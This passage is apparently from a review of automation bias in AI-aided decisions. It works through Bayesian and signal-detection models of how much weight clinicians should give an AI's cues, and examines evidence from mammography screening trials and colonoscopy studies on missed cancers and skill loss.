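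Beck and colleagues gave half the workers three correct suggestions first and the other half three wrong ones. They had expected this first impression to matter, but it made no clear difference to how the workers treated the next seven suggestions. Manzey and colleagues, however, found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good advice. Feedback may explain the difference. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair, so people discover that the aid was wrong. Beck's workers got no such signal, so those who mistook a wrong suggestion for a right one had no reason to trust the aid less.

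Workers with a less favourable view of AI let fewer errors through but also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate overall because more than half of the seven suggestions were wrong. Rejecting all seven without reading the tables would have scored 57%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same sceptics might well have done worse than the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues also measured these attitudes in only 1,230 of the workers, and people who dislike AI may differ from others in ways that affect accuracy.

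### Rejecting a machine that is right

One correct suggestion in Beck's experiment had an especially low acceptance rate of 21%, because recognising it as correct required knowing that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The lack of knowledge that led workers to reject this suggestion also led them to accept wrong ones. If expertise works by helping people check suggestions, it should reduce both errors.

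Experience could also make people less likely to accept a wrong flag by making them less willing to follow any advice. In Aubreville's experiment, reliance on the AI was scored from 0 (ignoring its figure) to 1 (adopting it). The score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience, from under five years to over fifteen. The analysis combined good and bad advice, so it can't show whether experienced pathologists were better at spotting errors or just harder to persuade. Aubreville suggests they may have made too little use of accurate advice.

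People also often give too little weight to advice from other people. Research that Aubreville cites suggests that they typically move about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would generally be more sensible if the two estimates are independent. By that measure, the pathologists' weight of 0.44 was closer to the sensible weight of 0.5 than to the weight of 1 that would indicate blind trust.

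The Swedish radiologists resisted the AI's flags much more than its reassurance. With AI, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. Just one of those six was on a healthy woman, so wrong flags did almost no harm. But there were few cases in which they could have, because the AI wrongly flagged only 15 of the 379 healthy women. The radiologists had probably already marked some of those 15 as suspicious, since they recalled a third of the healthy women without AI. The changes from suspicious to normal did more harm, since 57 of the 168 were on women with cancer.

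People do not always follow a machine, even when they know it is right. Warden and colleagues told half their participants that the cue was always correct but asked them to compare the object with the one they remembered. With the best cue, these participants were 92% accurate, when following it every time would have made them 100% accurate. Asking them to verify a perfect cue reduced their accuracy by some amount, because their memory was less reliable than the cue.

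*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger gap in a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good answers, or they may never have obtained them because they asked narrower questions than the researchers did. The result shows that access to a more accurate model does not by itself improve decisions, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from distrust.

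Such results help explain why researchers disagree about how common automation bias is among experts. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found contradictory results even among experiments with the same basic design, in which the AI suggests one answer and the expert accepts or rejects it. Some reported that experts deferred to the AI, and others found little or no sign of this. Ziadeh and Knoche blame the contradictions on incomplete descriptions of the tasks, too little context and too few tests with the system's intended users. They add that overloaded users may either follow an AI to save effort or stop using it because it adds to their work.

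People can become more careful when a machine has more power. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid would repair a fault by itself unless the operator vetoed the repair. Operators with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only gave recommendations, and coped better when it later failed completely. However, they had a fixed period to decide whether to veto, so they may have checked more because they had the time. Practice also strongly affected the results.

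Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others showing that people avoid an algorithm after they see it err, even when it still outperforms human judgement. In an experiment that measures only how often people accept wrong advice, this avoidance would look like an improvement, and someone who ignored the machine completely would get a perfect score.

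## Calculating how much weight a cue deserves

To call an operator's deference a bias, researchers need to know how far the cue should have moved her.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Consider screening software that flags 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, in a population where 0.5% of women have cancer. Among 10,000 women, the results would be:

| | Flag | No flag | All women |
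|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No cancer | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Share with cancer | 4.3% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

A flag raises the probability that a woman has cancer almost ninefold, but only to 1 in 23. If she isn't flagged, the probability falls to about 1 in 1,800, although one in ten cancers is among the unflagged women. A radiologist can therefore be right to feel reassured about each unflagged woman and still miss cancers by acting on that reassurance.

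The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 199, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence occurs with cancer than without it. A flag from this software has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10, or 9, and no flag has a ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. The radiologist's own reading multiplies the odds too. If she sees a shadow that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, the chance of cancer is about 47% if the software flags the shadow and about 1% if it doesn't.

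These figures depend heavily on prevalence. If half the women had cancer, as in many experiments, the same flag would mean a 90% chance of cancer, and no flag would mean a 10% chance.

### Moving the decision criterion

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but a radiologist has to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Signal detection theory connects the two. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how the theory treats an aided decision as the combined performance of two detectors, the human and the machine. Each has a discriminability, d′, which is the distance between its average evidence on cases with a target and on cases without one, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

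d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A d′ of 0 means guessing. The screening software above has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6.

The operator also needs a criterion. As Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, the best one depends on how common targets are and what each kind of error costs. If p is the prevalence, the operator should say "target" when her evidence has a likelihood ratio above:

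β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose her evidence, x, averages 0 on healthy cases and d′ on cases with cancer, with the same normal spread in both. The value of x at which the likelihood ratio equals β is:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

If β is 1, the criterion lies halfway between the two averages. Rarer targets push it up, and costlier misses pull it down.

A cue changes the odds before she weighs her own evidence, so it changes β. If the cue has a likelihood ratio of L, the criterion should move by:

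change in x* = −ln(L)/d′

A flag lowers the criterion and silence raises it. The better she is at the task, the less either should move her.

Take a radiologist with a d′ of 2 who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall. With the screening software above, she should behave as follows:

| | Criterion, x* | Cancers she recalls | Healthy women she recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
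| With software, flag | 0.59 | 92% | 28% |
| With software, no flag | 2.79 | 22% | 0.3% |
| With software, all women | | 85% | 3.0% |

This radiologist uses the software perfectly. She finds many more cancers and recalls fewer healthy women. But among the cancers the software misses, her detection rate falls from 62% to 22%.

That fall is steeper than the one from 71% to 39% in the mammogram test by Taib and colleagues. A drop in detection of unflagged cancers therefore doesn't prove automation bias, because using a good aid well also causes a drop. Researchers have to show that the drop was larger than the cue justified.

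In that test, the cue didn't justify any drop. Cancer was present in 14 of the 20 unflagged cases (70%) and 26 of the 40 flagged ones (65%), so the absence of a flag was, if anything, slight evidence of cancer. The readers didn't know this, or they would have ignored the software.

When the software gives no alert, the formula justifies a stricter criterion but not a less careful look. Meyer and Kuchar assume that an alert leaves the operator's evidence unchanged. But they cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggest otherwise, perhaps because people examine a case more carefully after an alert. If the lack of an alert leads a radiologist to skip part of the image, her d′ falls in the cases where the software may have missed something.

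### When human and machine share blind spots

All these calculations assume that human and machine errors are independent given the truth. Among women with cancer, the radiologist must be equally likely to miss a tumour whether the software finds it or misses it. The same must hold for false alarms on healthy women.

This is often untrue, because a faint tumour is hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect. Suppose a fifth of cancers are faint. The software finds 98% of the plain ones and 58% of the faint ones, or 90% overall. The radiologist, reading alone, finds 75% of the plain ones and 10% of the faint ones, or 62% overall.

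If her errors and the software's were independent, she would find 62% of the cancers that the software missed. But 84% of those cancers are faint, so she finds only about 20% of them, even though she has never seen the software's output. Together they miss 8% of cancers. A hospital that assumed independence and multiplied the two miss rates would predict 3.8%, less than half the actual figure.

Shared blind spots also affect how much weight the software's silence should get. For a plain tumour, silence is very strong evidence against cancer, with a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.90, or about 1/45. For a faint tumour, the ratio is 0.42/0.90, or nearly 1/2. If the radiologist sees something faint but suspicious, the software's silence should move her criterion only about a third as far as the average figures suggest. She can make that adjustment only if she knows what the software tends to miss.

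Agreement between the radiologist and the software can also mislead people. Suppose each has evidence for cancer with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the evidence is independent, the ratios multiply to 81, and the chance of cancer at 0.5% prevalence is 29%. If both are responding to the same feature of the image, the combined ratio is still 9 and the chance is 4.3%.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, already modelled the human and the machine as partially correlated channels. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out what happens between the extremes. They define overlap, λ, as the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has. When the two are equally capable, the ideal operator multiplies each side's log likelihood ratio by:

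1/(1 + λ)

If the two sources share no evidence, each counts in full. If they share all their evidence, each counts half, so the evidence is counted only once. If they share half, the chance of cancer in the example above is about 9%.

An operator who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the machine's counts the shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues show that a weak machine can then make her less accurate than she would be alone. If she gives the machine full weight, this can happen only when more than half its evidence repeats hers. At 90% overlap, the machine helps only if its capability (d′ squared, divided by two) is at least 80% of hers. But the harm is small. For someone who is right 76% of the time alone, a weak machine with 90% overlap lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In this model, double counting matters more because it wastes good advice than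 because it makes people less accurate.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting on its warnings, from reliance on it, which means not taking precautions while it is silent. An operator can comply often but rely little, or the reverse, so a single measure of "trust in the machine" misses part of her behaviour.

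Compliance should depend on the share of flags that are right, and reliance on the share of silences that are right. For the screening software, those shares are 4.3% and 99.94%. A radiologist should therefore treat its flags as a reason to look again and its silence as strong reassurance, even though the two cues change the odds of cancer by the same factor in opposite directions. The Swedish radiologists described earlier accepted the AI's reassurance far more readily than its flags. They may have been following a habit that suits ordinary screening better than it suited a test with many cancers.

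Excessive compliance produces commission errors, while excessive reliance produces omission errors. If the software's threshold is lowered, it flags more cases and misses fewer cancers, but each flag is weaker evidence of cancer. A hospital can therefore change which error its radiologists are likely to make without changing the software's d′.

### How people compare with the ideal

In most experiments that calculate the ideal shift, people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people followed wrong cues most of the time, because a person who gives a good aid the right weight will still follow most of its mistakes.

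In three experiments reported in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked participants to imagine they were geologists and sort images of randomly coloured dots into mostly blue and mostly orange. Each image had 52% of its dots in one colour and 48% in the other. Before each image appeared, an aid gave its judgement, which participants knew was right 93% of the time. After each image, they learned whether their own answer was right.

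Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. The aid itself was more accurate than that, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. An ideal operator with the same eyesight would have reached about 95% with the aid. On the images that the aid got wrong, however, she would have been right only about 38% of the time, compared with 84% without it, so an experimenter who looked only at those images would have called her badly biased.

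The participants' criteria differed by about 1.3 standard deviations after an "orange" judgement compared with after a "blue" one. The optimal difference was about 2.7, so the participants shifted their criteria roughly half as far as they should have.

Bartlett and McCarley also compared participants' performance with seven rules for combining human and machine judgements. The table shows the difference between each rule's predicted d′ and participants' actual d′ in the first experiment, where the aid gave both a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence.

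| Rule for combining the two judgements | Predicted d′ minus achieved d′ |
|---|---|
| Weigh both sides' evidence by how accurate each is | +1.06 |
| Weigh both sides' evidence equally | +0.97 |
| Shift the criterion by the optimal amount after each judgement from the aid | +0.75 |
| Answer "orange" if either side says orange | +0.52 |
| Always follow whichever side is more accurate | +0.37 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.16 |
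| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.23 |

People did better than they would have by tossing a coin, and about as well as if they had followed the aid on a random 93% of disagreements. But their criteria moved much less than that second rule predicts, so they weren't using it. Telling people how strong the aid's evidence was brought no measurable benefit, and neither did rewarding them with points in the third experiment.

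Later tests by the same researchers and others found similar inefficiency in tasks closer to real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people using a 93%-reliable aid performed closest to the coin-toss rule. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people did about as well as the least efficient rules predict. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) examines the explanation that people's criteria are "sluggish", meaning they move in the right direction but too little.

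Meyer and Kuchar cite decades of experiments in which people, even without a machine aid, adjusted their criterion too little when targets became rarer or the penalties for errors increased.

People also give weight to cues that deserve none. A warning that is equally common with and without a target has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not move the criterion. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to such warnings throughout the experiment. They found it especially hard to ignore a warning that was part of the display they were judging. People seem to start from a moderate weight and adjust it too little in either direction, so they rely too much on bad aids and too little on good ones.

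Meyer and Kuchar describe one exception, from a 1974 experiment by Ingleby. People listened for a sound with help from a light. When the light was highly accurate, they appeared to pay less attention to the sound and gave the light more weight, even though the sound alone was still the better guide. This resembles the automation bias that researchers find in cockpits and hospitals. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who gave the machine too little weight, had one easy-to-see image and no other task. An operator who must search a scan or monitor several instruments can save much more effort by following the machine, so she may give it too much weight.

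But even radiologists sometimes give a machine too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's estimates of the probability of disease. The radiologists underweighted the estimates and also neglected how much the estimates overlapped with what they already knew.

Kong and colleagues found the same underweighting among online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. The workers gave the model about a quarter of the ideal weight. Their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%, because even a small weight on good advice can change many answers. With GPT-4o, the workers reached 85%, while the model alone scored 88%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both scored about 79%. Newer models are far more capable, so people would probably lose more accuracy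 by underweighting their advice.

Overlap was low in that experiment, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting could do little harm. The overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning.

Kong and colleagues also simulated what would happen if workers followed a calibrated rule whenever they and the model disagreed. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the model on 92% of disagreements, compared with the workers' 70%, and raised their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, it lowered their accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the workers' confidence and the model's average accuracy on each question, while the workers could also read the answer and judge whether it made sense. So a person who departs from the calculated weight may know something the calculation leaves out.

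### How much a human and a machine can gain together

Even perfect weighting often brings only a modest gain. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest d′ that a human and a yes-or-no aid can reach together if their errors are independent. A good approximation is:

combined d′ = √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

Here d′ₕ is the human's sensitivity and d′ₐ is the aid's. If both are 1, the combined value is about 1.3. When targets are present half the time, a human and an aid that are each right 69% of the time can therefore reach 74% together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the human has a d′ of 1, the combined value is 2.06, which adds less than one percentage point to the aid's accuracy of 84%.

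When the operator and the aid differ greatly in ability, combining them therefore offers little benefit and risks a large loss. An operator who trusts a much better aid slightly too little will do worse than the aid alone, and one who trusts a much worse aid slightly too much will do worse than she would without it. Meyer and Kuchar add that the benefit is probably even smaller in practice, since the operator and the aid usually share some information. Their calculation leaves out effort, however, and an operator might welcome an aid that saved her work without making her more accurate.

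The type of cue matters too. In an experiment by Murrell that they describe, people had to find a slightly longer line among 16. A cue helped only when it indicated which group of four to search. This fits the search experiments described earlier, where much of a cue's value came from reducing the area to search. This form of the theory leaves out that benefit.

### Average gains and break-even reliability

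An aid can improve average accuracy while making some cases worse. In the letter search by Drew and colleagues, the software marked 75% of the targets, so people's overall detection rate was:

(0.75 × 97%) + (0.25 × 56%) ≈ 87%

Without the software, they found 81% of the targets. For every 100 targets, the software's marks helped them find 12 they would otherwise have missed, but led them to miss about 6 they would otherwise have found. If the targets were tumours, the marks would help some patients and harm others, and the average would not show that anyone had been harmed.

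At some point, the losses cancel the gains. If people are right v of the time when the cue is right, w of the time when it is wrong and u of the time without it, the break-even reliability is:

r = (u − w)/(v − w)

In the arrow experiment by Warden and colleagues, v was 89% and w was 13%. At the arrow's reliability of 83%, that gives the overall accuracy mentioned earlier:

(0.83 × 89%) + (0.17 × 13%) ≈ 76%

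Warden and colleagues give the unaided accuracy as 65% in one place and imply about 70% in another. The arrow would therefore stop helping when its reliability fell below 68% or 75%, depending on which figure is right.

This assumes that v and w stay the same as the arrow gets worse, which is unlikely. People who saw more wrong arrows would probably check the arrows more. If they were then right 40% of the time when the arrow was wrong and 85% of the time when it was correct, their accuracy with the arrow would equal the unaided 65% when the arrow was about 56% reliable.

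The estimates are close to one that Wickens and Dixon published in 2007, after combining the results of earlier experiments and finding that aids below about 70% reliability tended to be worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and warns that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

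These thresholds depend on how people use aids, not just on how much information the aids contain. An ideal operator would never be less accurate with an aid, because she would give a poor one very little weight and a worthless one none. A threshold exists only because people give poor aids too much weight. It also depends on how accurate people are without help. An aid that is right 80% of the time may help a trainee who is right 65% of the time but lower the accuracy of an expert who is right 95% of the time.

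No single reliability threshold can hold when one kind of error is worse than the other, because reliability gives wrong flags and missed targets equal weight. The screening software from the start of this section is 90% reliable. A more cautious version that finds only 60% of cancers but wrongly flags just 1% of healthy women would be almost 99% reliable. Among 10,000 women, it would make 895 fewer wrong flags but miss 15 more cancers. If radiologists simply followed the software, the less reliable version would be better whenever a missed cancer was more than about 60 times as bad as a wrong flag.

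## Effects on patients and clinical skill in routine use

Reader experiments show that wrong or missing cues mislead people, but they can't show how many patients come to harm. That depends on how often the software errs in a clinic and on whether anyone else catches the mistake. The best clinical evidence comes from mammography, from the CAD software that US clinics adopted from the late 1990s and, more recently, from AI systems.

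### The record of early CAD

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. At the seven that introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 mammograms of women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Yet radiologists found almost the same number of cancers, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that increase.

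False alarms rose while hardly any more cancers were found, as we would expect if radiologists were acting on wrong flags. But only seven facilities used the software, and their radiologists were still new to it.

Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it in a later period, 2003 to 2009, when CAD was familiar. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way, and specificity was almost identical (91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without). The extra false alarms had gone, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the marks, but the expected benefit had not appeared.

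One result in that study looks more like an omission error. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very small. Assignment to CAD was also not random, so the mammograms read with it may have differed in other ways.

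Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, blames how clinics evaluated and deployed CAD and how radiologists read alongside it. That is plausible, but the software was also weak, and neither study can separate the effects of weak software from those of poor use.

### How screening programmes use AI now

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. Programmes can add AI at several points in this process, and the risk of automation bias depends on where they add it.

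In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). In PRAIM, a German study of routine screening, software tagged some examinations as normal and gave a late warning about others (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as a separate reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in that study did not see its results while reading.

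| Use of AI | When the radiologist learns the result | Error it could invite |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting examinations by risk (MASAI) | Before reading, if she knows the score or how many people will read the examination | Searching low-risk examinations too lightly |
| Tagging examinations as normal (PRAIM) | Before reading | The same, with a more explicit reassurance |
| Marking suspicious regions (MASAI) | After a first look without marks | Acting on a wrong mark, or dropping a finding that has no mark |
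| Late warning (PRAIM) | After she has judged the examination unsuspicious | Acting on a wrong warning, or taking less care at first because a warning may follow |
| Separate reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Not while reading | Deferring to the software at the consensus meeting |

The normal tag carries the most obvious risk of reduced checking, because the radiologist sees the software's conclusion before she sees the image. A late warning can't narrow her first search this way. Eisemann and colleagues similarly write that the late warning limits automation bias, and that the normal tag may exploit it to reduce unnecessary recalls.

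### Cancers found between screenings

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%.

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women are safer, because screening can find harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has missed them or before it could have found them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the results. (Gommers also led the eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists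 described earlier.)

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial described in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. Allegretto presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That was enough to meet the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% increase.

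This is good evidence that the Swedish workflow as a whole did not raise women's risk of an interval cancer, even though most examinations had one reader instead of two. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the total combines women whom the software helped with women whose cancers it rated too low.

A rough calculation shows how large a loss the total could hide. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. If the same holds in Sweden, about 0.65 of the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that double reading finds would score below 10. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers found 45% fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read without it. The same percentage fall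 among the cancers scoring below 10 would mean about 0.29 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women, or 15 fewer among the 53,000 women in the AI group.

Radiologists found about 74 more cancers in that group than in the other, so a loss of 15 would not have been visible in the detection rate. It might not have shown up among the interval cancers either, since there were about 82 with AI and 93 without, and chance could easily move that difference by 15.

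None of this shows that the loss occurred. A score below 10 is weaker reassurance than an image without marks, and the radiologists first looked at each image unmarked. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms. This will let them compare how radiologists performed on low-risk examinations with and without AI, which is necessary to find such a loss.

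### Examinations tagged as normal

PRAIM already allows a rough version of that comparison. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and the software scored every examination, including those that radiologists read without it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The UK's GEMINI study found 10.4% more cancers with AI, without more recalls, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

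Much of PRAIM's gain came from the late warning. In the AI group, it appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. They rejected the warning in the other 1,156, so they weren't simply obeying it. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those rejections were right, because cancers missed at screening take two or three years to emerge.

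The examinations tagged as normal are where reduced checking would do its damage.

| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

In these examinations, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, a little more than half the 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. The other 16 could have been missed through omission errors like those in Taib and colleagues' experiment, but they are few compared with the 204 cancers found after a late warning.

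However, the difference is based on only 45 cancers in total, and its statistical significance is borderline. The other results in the table also don't suggest that radiologists cleared these women without proper scrutiny, since they sent as many to consensus meetings and recalled slightly more of them.

The two groups weren't properly comparable either. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could see the normal tag in their worklist before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for the tagged examinations, then switched to their usual one for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected their main results for this, but not the counts in the table. A radiologist who noticed something worrying in a tagged examination could also have switched viewers before submitting her report. If her colleague wasn't using the AI viewer either, any cancer in that examination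 would have counted for the control group.

Radiologists read tagged examinations faster, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations that had neither a tag nor a warning. Some of the difference may not be due to the tag, because the tagged images were presumably easier and the study could not time the control group.

Even if the tag did make radiologists hurry, hurrying may have been sensible. In the AI group, they found one cancer per 7,700 tagged examinations, which would take one person about 84 hours to read at the mean time of 39 seconds each. They found one per 64 untagged examinations, which takes one reader a little over an hour. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

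That estimate counts only detected cancers. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will not be included until PRAIM has its interval-cancer results. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

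### Better detection and worse misses

On July 21, 2026, a week after Taib and colleagues' paper appeared, *Radiology* published a study that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. McCabe and colleagues compared screening before and after US clinics introduced an AI workflow made by DeepHealth, the company where McCabe works. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026).

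*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 general radiologists in the study found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after. The later rate was similar to the 4.76 found by the 35 breast specialists using the same workflow, whose rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% compared with 9.06%.

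*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance* describes software that drew boxes around suspicious areas and graded them while the radiologist was reading. If the radiologist decided not to recall a woman whose examination the software rated suspicious, a breast specialist could review the case. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI marks and the specialist review. Hall notes that the radiologists knew about this review, which may have influenced how many women they recalled.

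The second look catches a cancer that the software flagged and the radiologist dismissed, but if the software flagged nothing, no specialist sees the case. McCabe and colleagues had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so they couldn't tell whether radiologists had become worse at finding cancers that the software missed.

The mix of cases probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the readers do, although Pesapane attributes it to the readers. Taib and colleagues tested experienced screening readers, while McCabe and colleagues found gains only among generalists. But in Taib and colleagues' test, the software had missed 35% of the cancers, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 points. If that drop is the same everywhere, software that misses 35% of cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points, and AI marks would have to raise detection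 of the other cancers by 17 points to make up for it. If the software misses 10%, the loss is about 3 points, and a gain of under 4 points on the rest is enough.

The 32-point difference may not hold in a clinic either. Without AI, the test readers correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged, whereas radiologists in MASAI correctly cleared 98.5% of all women without cancer. The test cases were unusually difficult, but readers probably also report suspicions they would let pass at work when the set is full of cancers and there is no patient to recall. If readers in routine practice already miss more of the faint cancers without AI, there are fewer that AI could cause them to miss.

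Readers who know they are being tested may concentrate harder, or take less care because a mistake harms nobody. A short test also can't show how readers' checking changes over months of use, and neither can PRAIM, which collected its data while radiologists were still getting used to the software. Eisemann and colleagues warn that the radiologists' behaviour could change as they become more familiar with it.

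Software in routine use can also make many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. By those figures, it did worse than even the error-prone software in Taib and colleagues' test. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because each saw its alerts one patient at a time.

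### Detection after the software is switched off

AI might also make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that marks suspicious growths on colonoscopy video raises the adenoma detection rate while it is running. Two randomised trials described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found increases from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

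In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points remained statistically significant after adjustment for other differences.

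Unlike most of the experiments so far, this study measured performance with no cue on the screen, so the doctors could not have been following a wrong mark or relying on the absence of a mark. But it was observational, and the review lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and trends unrelated to AI. A change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI could lower the rate even if every doctor performed as well as before.

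The published confidence interval, a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points, may also be too narrow. It almost exactly matches the interval we get by treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them. The average could shift considerably if a few doctors temporarily performed worse or took on a larger share of the work.

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, Budzyń and colleagues' data can't show whether the doctors lost a skill or only changed how they searched. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to a box appearing when something needed attention, and searched less actively when the AI was off. That habit might fade after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that had directly measured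 skill loss.

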